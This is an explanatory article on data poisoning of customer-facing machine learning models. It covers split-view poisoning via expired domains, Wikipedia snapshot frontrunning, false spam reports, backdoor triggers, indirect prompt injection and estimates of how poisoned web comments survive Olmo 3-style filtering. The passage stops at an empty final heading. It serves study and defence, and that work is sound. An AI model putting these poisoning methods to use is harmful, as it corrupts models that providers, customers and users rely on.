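# How contaminated data becomes trusted training data, and what it does to machine learning models built for customers

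## Models trained and served for customers, and what data poisoning is

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a machine learning model learns. It is a concern wherever a company trains a model on data it did not produce. Spam filters learn from messages and users' reports about them, language models learn from web pages, and a credit model may learn from the records of several banks. A contributor is anyone whose data can end up in a training set, such as a web author, a user who presses a "report" button, a business partner, or a seller of datasets. Most contributors have no interest in the model, but a few do. Once poisoned data from one of them is in the training set, the set is contaminated, whether or not anyone has noticed.

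The provider is the organisation that trains or serves a model for others, and the customer is the person or organisation that uses the model or has it built. One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a bank that gives a provider its loan records and gets a model back is both a customer and a contributor.

Data poisoning is older than today's AI products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

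### How a model learns from examples

Take the spam filter. The provider collects a large number of past messages, each with a label, "spam" or "not spam". The model is a function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, and training is a search for values of those numbers that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, a paper on attacks against image classifiers, write the search as

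$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $S$ examples, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta$ is the model with parameters $\Theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's output is from the label. Trainers usually can't find the exact best parameters, so they use heuristic methods and then check the result on a validation set, which is labelled data kept out of training.

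The sum treats every example the same way. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers on poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) write a poisoned training set as $\mathcal{D}' = \mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p$, the clean examples plus the poisoned ones. Using this set in the formula adds terms to the sum, but the formula doesn't record who supplied them, and training fits the poisoned labels for the same reason it fits the clean ones.

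The share $|\mathcal{D}_p| / |\mathcal{D}'|$ is the poisoning rate. It is easy to confuse with the number of poisoned items, but the same number can give very different rates. A thousand poisoned items make up 10 per cent of a set of ten thousand but 0.01 per cent of a set of ten million.

Language models learn in much the same way, except that most of the text needs no human-written labels. The model predicts the next piece of text, and training compares the prediction with what actually follows. This makes very large training sets possible. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) for the most efficient training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes datasets of this kind as "beyond what humans can scrutinize".

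Providers usually train a model more than once because conditions change. Spammers change their wording, for example, and the readings from a factory's sensors drift as the equipment ages. Each retraining uses data collected since the last one, often by the system itself while it was running. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an extreme case, as it learned from its conversations with users on Twitter. Microsoft released it in 2016 and took it down less than 24 hours later, after users had taught it offensive statements.

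Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular use. It is attractive because it saves time and computation. Gu and colleagues reported that training an image model from scratch could take weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one often took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Language models usually go through several rounds of fine-tuning, including one on people's ratings of the model's answers, known as preference feedback. Each round brings in a different set of contributors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) surveys attacks on the web text used for initial training, the worked examples used for instruction tuning, and the ratings. An outsider can add to the web text just by publishing a page, but poisoning the examples or ratings requires access to a later part of the pipeline.

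### Four ways of building a model for customers

The simplest arrangement is a shared model, which a provider trains on many contributors' data and serves to all its customers. A large email service's spam filter works like this. Vassilev and colleagues report that around 2016 attackers tried several times to shift what Gmail's filter treated as spam by sending millions of emails. The attackers needed no relationship with Google to send mail, and a shift in the filter would have affected every mailbox that used it.

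Many providers instead start from a base model and fine-tune it for each customer. Contamination can then enter through the base model's training data or through the smaller dataset that each customer supplies. Contamination in a customer's dataset affects only that customer, unless the provider reuses the data. Weaknesses in the base model can affect every application built on it, which is why Vassilev and colleagues treat such models as a supply-chain problem. An attacker who wants to harm many customers would prefer to target the base model.

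In a third arrangement, several organisations pool their data because none of them has enough alone. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, studied groups of up to about twenty parties, such as banks or hospitals, that send their records to a central server. The server trains a joint model on all the records and a separate model on each party's records. A party receives the joint model only if that model makes fewer errors than the party's separate model on validation data the party supplied. To protect privacy, no party sees another's records, but this also prevents an honest party from checking the others' data.

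The release rule only partly fills that gap. It discourages parties from sending in junk, which would make the joint model worse for everyone. But in Hayes and Ohrimenko's experiments, the joint model still beat the single-party models when part of the pooled data was contaminated, so the rule would have released it to every party.

In outsourced training, the customer has the data and the model design but lacks the computing power, and pays a provider to train the model. Gu and colleagues assume that the customer does not fully trust the provider and accepts the finished model $\Theta'$ only if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level, $\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, \mathcal{D}_{valid}) \geq a^*$. A dishonest provider can alter the data, the training settings or the parameters themselves. Outside contributors also remain a risk, because the customer may have collected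 its data from the web or bought it, and an honest provider will train on whatever data it receives.

### What counts as data poisoning, and what attackers want from it

Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying items. The definition doesn't require a break-in. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a classification that Microsoft drew up with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists whether each attack violates the traditional notion of authorised access. It classifies poisoning as an attack that doesn't, unlike a provider planting a backdoor in a customer's model.

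How practical poisoning is depends largely on how much control an attacker can get over the training data. Vassilev and colleagues write that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. They also note that developers now scrape training text from a wide range of public sources, and that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of some public datasets. Both can be true, because control over a private, curated dataset is hard to get, whereas a provider that trains on open contributions has already given its contributors some control.

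Researchers usually sort poisoning by aim. The first aim is general degradation, which makes the model worse overall. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical dataset used to predict a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. With a poisoning rate of 8 per cent, the researchers changed the predicted dose by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. Damage on that scale tends to show up in ordinary accuracy measurements, so this is the easiest kind of poisoning to notice, though not necessarily before it does harm.

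An attacker seeking a targeted error wants the model to get particular cases wrong and doesn't mind if it handles everything else correctly. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), security guidance for Microsoft's engineers, gives the example of someone who submits antivirus software to a malware detection service as though it were malware. If the model learns to classify that software as malware, customers' copies are flagged and removed. Average accuracy hardly changes, because one program is a tiny part of what the service classifies.

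The third aim is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier for US traffic signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. On images without the sticker, it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have noticed little wrong. A backdoor is harder to carry out than the other two aims, since someone has to get the poisoned examples into training and later include the trigger in an input to the finished model.

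Some attacks do not fit just one of these categories. Hayes and Ohrimenko imagine a malicious bank in a pool of lenders that creates an artificial link in its own records between, for example, applicants of one race and rejected mortgage applications. The joint model learns the link, and the other banks start rejecting these applicants, some of whom may then become customers of the malicious bank. This resembles a targeted error, except that the target is a whole group of people. It also resembles a backdoor whose trigger occurs naturally in the victims' data, so the attacker does not need to do anything after training.

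### False text that a model takes in while answering

When a user asks a question, many chatbots fetch documents and give them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If one of the documents is false, the answer may be false too. If a document contains hidden instructions, the model may follow them, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an attack on the deployed system because the attacker changes what the model receives at run time, not the training data.

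Removing a false document from the collection keeps it out of the next answer, but a falsehood from the training data is stored in the model's parameters, spread among millions or billions of numbers. Deleting the original web page does not change a model that has already trained on it.

Some researchers use the term more loosely, to include poisoning an AI agent's long-term memory or its retrieval collection, where bad data can persist between sessions without any training. One web page can also do both kinds of harm if a chatbot fetches it today and a provider trains its next model on a crawl that includes it.

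### Microsoft's 2019 statement

On 7 February 2019 Microsoft announced a paper on the security of its own AI products. Microsoft's list of findings included that, over time, "low-confidence malicious data becomes high-confidence trusted data", provided that the data's structure and formatting remain correct and there are enough malicious data points. Microsoft also noted that models are largely unable to tell malicious input from harmless but unusual data, and that attackers don't need to compromise a dataset if they are free to contribute to it.

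A security team made the statement as a warning to other security engineers, under the heading "Our early findings suggest that". The announcement contains no experiment, gives no figure for "sufficiently high", and does not specify whether the relevant quantity is a share of the data or a count. It also does not define confidence, which might mean a score that a model assigns to an item or the standing that a data pipeline gives to a source. On the paper's download page, Microsoft (2024) describes the contents as "some early thinking" together with lessons from building its own services.

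The conditions are still informative. Automatic input checks are best at verifying correct formatting, so the first condition means that data can pass a format check and still have bad content. Nine months later, Marshall and colleagues were telling Microsoft's engineers to assume that both their training data and its suppliers had been compromised, and one of their review questions concerned data that is "properly formatted but overtly biased". The second condition is an empirical claim, and whether it holds will depend on the model and the attacker's goal.

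### Three meanings of "trusted"

The word "trusted" in Microsoft's sentence can carry at least three meanings, and the claim gets stronger or weaker with each.

"Trusted" may mean only that the data has passed the pipeline's checks and gone into training. Such data is accepted data. Marshall and colleagues use "trusted" this way when they describe compromised data as "ingested/trusted for model creation", where the slash makes the two verbs near synonyms. An abuse report with every field filled in and a plausible label can pass these checks and still be a lie.

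Data can also be trusted only in the sense that nobody checks where it came from any more. Suppose a provider merges user reports, purchased records and scraped pages into one table. Unless someone has kept each item's provenance, the record of where it came from, who supplied it and what was done to it, a row from an anonymous account looks just like a row from a paying partner. Marshall and colleagues describe a related case, in which a company scrapes oil futures prices from a well-known and reputable website. Attackers later break into the site, but the company keeps scraping because it still trusts the site's name.

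In the most demanding sense, trusted data is reference data, the standard against which the system judges new data. A filter that looks for anomalies needs data that defines what is normal, and providers commonly use data they have already accepted. Vassilev and colleagues cite work on detectors that watch industrial control systems for intrusions. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from periods of normal operation, and an attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during such a period can leave the detector unable to detect a real attack later. This sort of contamination changes both the model and the standard for accepting new data.

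Data can be trusted in one of these ways and not in another. A provider may train on a batch of user reports but judge new reports only against a small set that its staff have checked by hand. Another may keep full provenance for every item and still let recent data define what is normal. Microsoft's phrase "high-confidence" suggests that as similar items accumulate, the system has less and less basis for flagging the next one. If Microsoft meant only that the data was accepted, the sentence is close to a truism, since data that passes the checks is accepted. The stronger claim can be true only if accepted data feeds back into the checks, and the announcement gives no evidence of how often that happens.

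## Routes by which outsiders' data enters a shared training set

In most experiments on data poisoning, researchers alter part of a training set themselves and measure what happens to the model, without asking how an outsider would have reached the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers do this, and they tried to answer the question for datasets that come from the web. The evidence for other routes is mostly thinner.

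The evidence also differs in strength. Some comes from researchers who show that an attack would work, usually on a private copy of the data. Some comes from outsiders' attempts, where there is hostile data but no proof that it changed a model. An attack is confirmed only if hostile data went into training and altered the model, and few of the best-known cases meet that standard.

### Web addresses whose content changes

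Outsiders can publish their own web pages or write in the comment sections of pages that others own. A provider collecting from the web sees an address and whatever the server returns on the day of the visit. Some well-known image datasets are too big to share as files, and copying the images raises privacy and copyright problems, so their maintainers publish an index that pairs each image's web address with a caption. One such index, LAION-5B, has five billion entries, and the images it lists add up to several hundred terabytes. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainer did.

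Carlini and colleagues call the weakness split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and a later user can get different images from the same address. An attacker can cause this without breaking into a website, since owners only lease their domain names. When an owner stops paying, someone else can register the name and decide what its addresses return. The index still shows the old address and caption, so the entry looks unchanged.

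The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as buyable only if it had expired and a registrar listed it for sale. Older datasets had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 6.48 per cent in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces, compared with 0.29 per cent in the English-language part of LAION-5B. But new datasets were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, 0.1 per cent of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

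About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images. For $1,000, the paper's text gives 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images, depending on the dataset, while its table gives 0.01 to 0.61 per cent. The difference hardly matters, since earlier attacks on models of this type had often needed only 0.01 per cent.

Expired domains are a risk only if people still download the datasets. To measure this, the researchers bought six domains for each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the traffic. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's addresses on the purchased domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that dataset. By this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

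They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025 per cent of the dataset) that an attacker with $1,000 could have replaced, and trained a model to match images with text. The attack aimed to make the model put a particular image in the wrong category, and it succeeded 60 per cent of the time. A second attack of the same size made an image filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. Unlike in earlier experiments, the simulated attacker could not change captions.

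The researchers also looked for signs of existing attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC3M, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. This wasn't an attack, but anyone downloading the dataset would have received the advertisements with the old captions attached. In LAION-400M they found nothing suspicious, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains whose images had changed. The paper demonstrates split-view poisoning thoroughly but reports no known victim.

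The researchers recommended that each index include a cryptographic hash for every image, which is a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file produces a different string, so anyone downloading the dataset can discard images that don't match. Some maintainers responded, and six of the ten datasets now publish hashes, including CC3M and LAION-400M. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download tool.

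Websites often resize or recompress images for harmless reasons, and the altered files no longer match their original hashes. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly, so a user who required matching hashes would lose most of the dataset. Hashes also help only if people check them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes at all.

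### Snapshots of sites that anyone can edit

Other maintainers copy the content themselves and distribute the copy, so every user gets the same data. Wikipedia, for example, forbids crawling the live site and publishes a complete snapshot twice a month, which many language datasets draw on. English Wikipedia supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018.

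Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, about half of it within five minutes. A snapshot, however, preserves whatever was on a page when it was copied. An attacker who knows when that will happen needs only a short-lived edit, because correcting the page later doesn't change the copy. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning poisoning. They found that Wikipedia copies its articles in such a regular order that they could usually predict when an article would be copied to within about 30 minutes.

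The researchers made no edits. They estimated the exposure from 18 months of public edit records, with a calculation that can be written as

$$\mathcal{A} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} (1 - p_i)(1 - \ell_i)$$

Volunteers will probably undo a bad edit to Wikipedia before the snapshot if it is made too early, but an edit made too late misses the snapshot. With the best timing, an estimated 6.5 per cent of English Wikipedia articles could be poisoned. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median across the other languages was 8.2 per cent. Smaller editions change less between snapshots, which makes the timing easier to predict.

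According to the paper, an attacker would probably fall well short of 6.5 per cent, because Wikipedia limits how fast accounts can edit and blocks abusive addresses. But the calculation allows only one try per article, and an attacker interested in a few pages could keep trying. The estimate still shows that quick moderation of the live site protects the snapshot less than one might expect, because about a third of corrections take more than an hour.

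The paper proposes two changes. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place throughout. If moderators take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit and the copying takes 24, this protects about $1 - 2.5/24$, or nearly 90 per cent, of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before release. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots.

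Neither change would help much with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language models train on. It has no moderators who could correct a page during a waiting period, and no agreed original to compare a page with. The paper suggests trusting content only if it appears on many sites, which makes an attack harder but still possible.

Lakera, an AI security company, describes an alleged case of real contamination through public pages. It writes that in January 2025 researchers documented a fine-tuned DeepSeek model that had picked up hidden prompts from code comments on GitHub, the code-sharing site. If that is right, it goes further than anything Carlini and colleagues found. But the account is unverified, and it comes second-hand from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

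Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* relays a case that is better documented but of a different kind. A journalist published a made-up ranking of the best hot-dog eaters among technology reporters, with himself first, and within 24 hours leading chatbots were repeating it. The chatbots most likely found the page through live search, because providers don't normally retrain large models within a day, so this was probably not data poisoning, despite the title.

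### Reports and samples from customers

A provider that runs a spam filter or a malware detector needs its customers to report mistakes, because they see them first. Anyone with an account can usually send a report. The provider knows more about these contributors than about web authors, since each report comes with an account, an internet address and a time. But attackers can buy both accounts and addresses on the black market.

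Gmail is the best-documented example. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam" to shift the boundary the filter had learned between wanted and unwanted mail. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

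This first-hand account dates the attempts later than NIST's catalogue does, and it describes the attackers sending false reports, not just emails. The catalogue may describe different attempts or have the date wrong. The difference in method matters for defenders because a false report gives the filter a wrong label directly, while spam sent without a report comes with no label.

Google confirmed the attempts, but Bursztein doesn't say whether any of them changed the filter. He advises providers to prevent a small group of users or addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, and not to give users' reports too much weight. Both precautions make sense only if the people sending reports can influence the model.

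Attackers also send false reports to get legitimate content punished. Bursztein mentions a group from the forum 4chan that left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking. He treats this as a form of data poisoning, but by the definition used here it would count only if a model later trained on the ratings, and he doesn't claim that one did.

The second well-known case concerns VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files to see how many antivirus products flag them. Security companies use the uploads to improve their own detectors, so a stranger's file can end up in several companies' training data. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a sudden rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can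 demand payment. Many of the samples had reached VirusTotal within a short time, and all had the same compile time, which is when the code was turned into a program. Someone had used a tool to generate variants of a single file. Some of the variants didn't run, but they were still labelled as ransomware.

The catalogue lists the case as an incident rather than a researchers' exercise, and the actor as unknown. According to an early version of the entry, in Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, a copy of a change to MITRE's files, the variants poisoned the dataset that machine learning models use to recognise this family. The evidence in the entry supports only the narrower claim that someone flooded the site with near-copies and several antivirus companies labelled broken files as ransomware. It remains unclear whether any company trained on those labels and whether its detector got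 worse. The entry doesn't establish a motive either, and a person testing which changes would escape detection might have left similar traces.

Some customers send training data in bulk for a model of their own. Marshall and colleagues tell Microsoft's engineers to ask what happens if that data is malicious and the service itself is the target. In one of their hypothetical attacks, a customer knows of a flaw in open-source software that the provider uses and uploads a training file that exploits it. This ordinary break-in would work even if the model learned nothing from the file, so a provider that checks uploads only for misleading content could miss it.

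### Live conversation

The usual example of this route is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, because anyone with a Twitter account could write to it. Microsoft could see every message, but Tay replied immediately, which left little time to review them. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account. Microsoft did so in less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

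In Microsoft's apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), vice president Peter Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering, tested Tay with diverse groups of users and stress-tested it under various conditions. Microsoft then wanted a larger audience because it expected the AI to "get better and better" with more interaction. Instead, he wrote, a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" exploited a vulnerability.

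It's less clear how Tay learned, or whether learning caused the offensive tweets. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported that Tay's website promised the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. A Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", and the magazine wrote that the bot first parroted users and then produced offensive remarks of its own.

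Parroting a user's words requires no change to a program's model, but Tay's own remarks are harder to explain. Tay may have updated its model from the day's conversations, which would be data poisoning in the strict sense. It may also have used recent messages as input for its next replies, or drawn on offensive text from its original training data. Lee did not say in his apology which of these happened. The attack on Tay and the harm it did are beyond dispute, but people often cite it as a case of data poisoning when that has not been confirmed.

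### Purchased and contracted data

Providers also buy datasets, license archives and pay contractors to write or label examples. A stranger can't simply submit data this way, but the seller's employees and freelancers can change it, as can anyone who breaks into the seller's systems. The seller may also have collected much of the data from the web. The provider typically receives a finished file and knows only which company sold it.

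Public datasets show how the origins of data can get lost. Carlini and colleagues found that people rarely download the largest image collections in full, and mostly use smaller sets drawn from them. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from the English part of LAION-5B. A company that buys a product based on the smaller set may never learn that the images come from a list of old web addresses, some on domains that have since expired.

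Marshall and colleagues advise engineers to list their data suppliers alongside their software suppliers and to ask themselves how they verify that each is trustworthy. If a model trains on an online data feed, they also suggest asking whether the supplier is able to tell its users about a breach. However, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the datasets and ready-made models it gets from others. The programme concentrated on inspecting finished models, partly because buyers often can't see the original training data.

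A case in MITRE's catalogue shows what can go wrong at a supplier. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, had a code repository that was meant to be private but let anyone register an account. An outside researcher found keys there to the company's cloud storage, which included 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that someone with access to the training data could have made the finished model misclassify people at will. Every customer would then have received that model from a supplier they had no reason to doubt. The entry gives no sign that anyone altered the data.

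In the other case, from September 2025, someone published a software package under the name of Postmark, an email service, so that AI agents could send mail through the service. The first versions worked properly. Once the package had passed 1,000 downloads a week, its publisher released a new version that secretly copied every email to the publisher's own address. A dataset that a provider refreshes every month has a similar weakness, because checking the first delivery doesn't show whether later ones are safe. A patient attacker could supply good data until the provider stopped looking closely.

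These sources show that outsiders' data can enter a training set through purchased data. They offer hypothetical examples and reasons for concern, but don't show that anyone has used this route to change a customer's model.

### Organised protest

The Poison Fountain project launched in January 2026, asking website owners to put hidden links on their pages. Visitors don't see the links, but crawlers collecting data for AI companies may follow them to a supply of bad training data. According to Futurism, the data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs, and the project promises "a practically endless stream" of it. On the project's website, its members say they regard machine intelligence as a threat to the human species and want to damage it.

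Most of what is known about the members comes from one anonymous source, who told the technology news site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, which also relies on The Register, puts their number at five. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says the idea came from a paper that Anthropic, an AI company, published in October 2025 on how few malicious documents an attacker needs. If the source is right about the members' jobs, some of them may know how AI companies filter their data, which an ordinary website owner wouldn't. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

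The project has had at least some uptake. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for the popular forum software Discourse, places such links on every forum page for visitors who haven't logged in. By default it also tells crawlers to stay away from the linked pages through robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should not collect. The bad code therefore mainly reaches providers whose crawlers ignore that file. Carlini and colleagues observed that the tools people use to download image datasets ignore it.

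Poison Fountain is thus an openly declared attempt, and these accounts report no effect on a model. Futurism wrote at the time that it was unclear how many sites would join and whether AI companies could easily filter the material out. There is also some reason to doubt that the project will work. Carlini and colleagues note that large models cope well with random errors in their training data, and that tiny amounts of poison work when an attacker aims at a particular mistake. Poison Fountain seems intended to make models write worse code in general, which would probably take far more material than teaching a model one specific error.

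## How a contaminated contribution passes the filters

Text that an outsider adds to a public web page must pass through a provider's data pipeline before it reaches a model. The pipeline is a series of programs that discards most of a web crawl and turns the rest into a training set. Commercial providers seldom publish theirs in detail, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, does. Its report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the number of documents left after almost every stage, so a reader can follow an ordinary page with a hostile comment at the bottom from start to finish.

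### From crawl to training set

The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, which held 252.6 billion documents. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of Common Crawl, found content from the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. Those pages aren't training data yet, but a provider that starts from Common Crawl has to filter them out itself.

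A stored page is code that mixes text with menus, scripts and placeholders for advertisements. An extraction program removes these and keeps what appears to be the page's content. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training sets, compared three sources of extracted text by training models on each and scoring the models on standard tests. Text from two of the programs led to about the same scores, and the team chose Resiliparse because it ran eight times faster than the other. The Olmo team also uses it. Extraction often keeps readers' comments because they are ordinary text, but the output doesn't reliably mark where the article ends and the comments begin.

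The pipeline then applies fixed rules. It drops pages whose addresses are on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that are very short or very long, have too many symbols or too few letters, are repetitive, or contain common spam phrases. The blocklist comes closest to a check for hostile contributors, but it works by address, so it won't catch a hostile contributor's comment on a respectable gardening blog.

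Next, a small classifier estimates each document's language, and the pipeline keeps the English ones. FineWeb, a widely used dataset of web text, keeps documents that score at least 0.65 out of 1 for English. According to *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends that dataset to other languages, about 40 per cent of Common Crawl documents reach this score. The classifier does not check accuracy, so a false claim in good English can score as well as a true one. Together, the rules and the language filter cut the Olmo collection by 84.6 per cent, to 38.8 billion documents.

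Most of the remaining documents were copies. Removing exact duplicates left 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-duplicates left 9.8 billion. The pipeline keeps the most recent document from each group of near-identical ones. So if someone comments on a page between two crawls, and the two copies still count as near-identical, the pipeline keeps the version with the comment. A last pass deletes long passages that recur across documents, such as standard footers.

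The quality classifier comes closest to judging what a document contains. The Olmo team trained it to distinguish good text from a large sample of ordinary web pages. The good text was mostly conversations with AI assistants and plain-language explanations from a question-and-answer forum. The score therefore measures how much a document resembles clear, helpful writing, and a confident false answer can resemble it closely. The team sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, discarded low-scoring ones and repeated some of the best up to seven times. The final mix contained about 3.15 billion web documents, a third of those left after deduplication.

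None of these stages tests for hostile intent, largely because developers keep a filter if models trained on the filtered data do better on benchmarks. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) shows that each step in its pipeline raised these scores. Developers also loosen filters to keep useful data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the usual thresholds removed substantial amounts of good technical text, so Beam's developers sorted pages by subject and then filtered each subject differently. This is a sensible way to build a capable model, but a few hundred poisoned pages among billions would hardly change a benchmark score, so developers would get no sign that the filters had let the pages through.

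### An estimate for public comments

Victoria Graf and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to measure how much hostile text would get through a pipeline of this kind. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* they concentrate on comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they don't own. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

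$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured}, \text{injectable})$$

Here $P(\text{injectable})$ is the chance that a crawled page has a place where strangers can add text. $P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable})$ is the chance that text added there survives crawling and extraction, and the last factor is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

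For the first factor, the team examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 snapshot of Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of them. They estimated the other two by simulation, because posting false comments on real sites could have harmed the sites and their readers. In stored copies of the pages, they replaced the existing comments with poisoned questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and then ran Resiliparse. The extracted text still contained the poison in 71.9 per cent of cases. To check the simulation, they posted test comments to a private installation of WordPress, the software behind 85 per cent of the comment pages they found. These comments also appeared in the extracted text.

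The researchers then applied the Olmo 3 filters. The fixed rules passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the language filters passed 40.4 per cent of those, and the quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left, which makes 5.5 per cent overall. Deduplication made no difference, as one would expect when the pages around the comments differ. The whole estimate is

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

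or about 0.13 per cent of crawled pages. The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent without explaining the difference, but the measured factors support the lower number.

Graf and colleagues point out that this is more than Wikipedia's share of the Olmo 3 documents, which is 0.067 per cent. The comparison is rough because Wikipedia's figure is a share of the data after filtering, while the estimate for comments is a share of the pages before filtering. Since the rules and the language filter alone removed 84.6 per cent of the documents, the surviving poisoned pages would make up about 0.9 per cent of the remainder, if deduplication affected them no more than other pages.

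However, the estimate assumes that an attacker comments on every page with a comment section. In a separate count of 372,883 such pages, the researchers found that only 84,429, or 23 per cent, had a form that accepted posts without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the estimate from 0.13 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that some of the sites probably also have spam protection that doesn't show in the page's code. The comparison with Wikipedia therefore gives an idea of scale but can't show which source is more exposed to attackers.

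An attacker may need far fewer pages than that. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor, as an experiment on models of several sizes found, a success rate of 0.13 per cent would mean trying about 190,000 crawled pages. Only about 6,300 of those would have a comment section, although the attacker couldn't know in advance which pages a crawler would visit.

To test whether the filters reacted to the poison, the team also ran the pages with their original comments. Of these, 7.2 per cent passed, compared with 5.5 per cent of the poisoned versions. The researchers don't consider the difference significant. It may be real, since poisoned pages passed only about three-quarters as often, but a filter that recognised the poison would have produced a far wider gap. The team also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback on which versions had passed, but the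 pass rate didn't rise significantly. This suggests that a comment's wording has little effect on whether its page passes.

Advertisements, which also let strangers place text on a page, failed for a different reason. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages and found no text advertisements, because Common Crawl saves a page before running the scripts that load them. The team then revisited 10,000 pages with a browser that ran the scripts. About three-quarters of the slots loaded inside separate frames whose contents the extraction program couldn't read, and the few slots with readable text contained none written by an advertiser. Web browsers isolate advertisements for security reasons, which also protects training data. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles, which site owners publish as part of the page.

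Some providers add another stage, in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four kinds of poison, using pages that had already passed the filters. Rewriting almost always removed poison that depended on odd text. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0 per cent. A planted claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent. In examples meant to make a model give harmful answers when a trigger appears, the trigger survived in 6.7 per cent of documents but the harmful content survived in 70 per cent. Because rewriting is supposed to preserve meaning, it offers some protection against backdoors with strange-looking triggers but little against false claims in ordinary prose.

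### What the accepted comments do to a model

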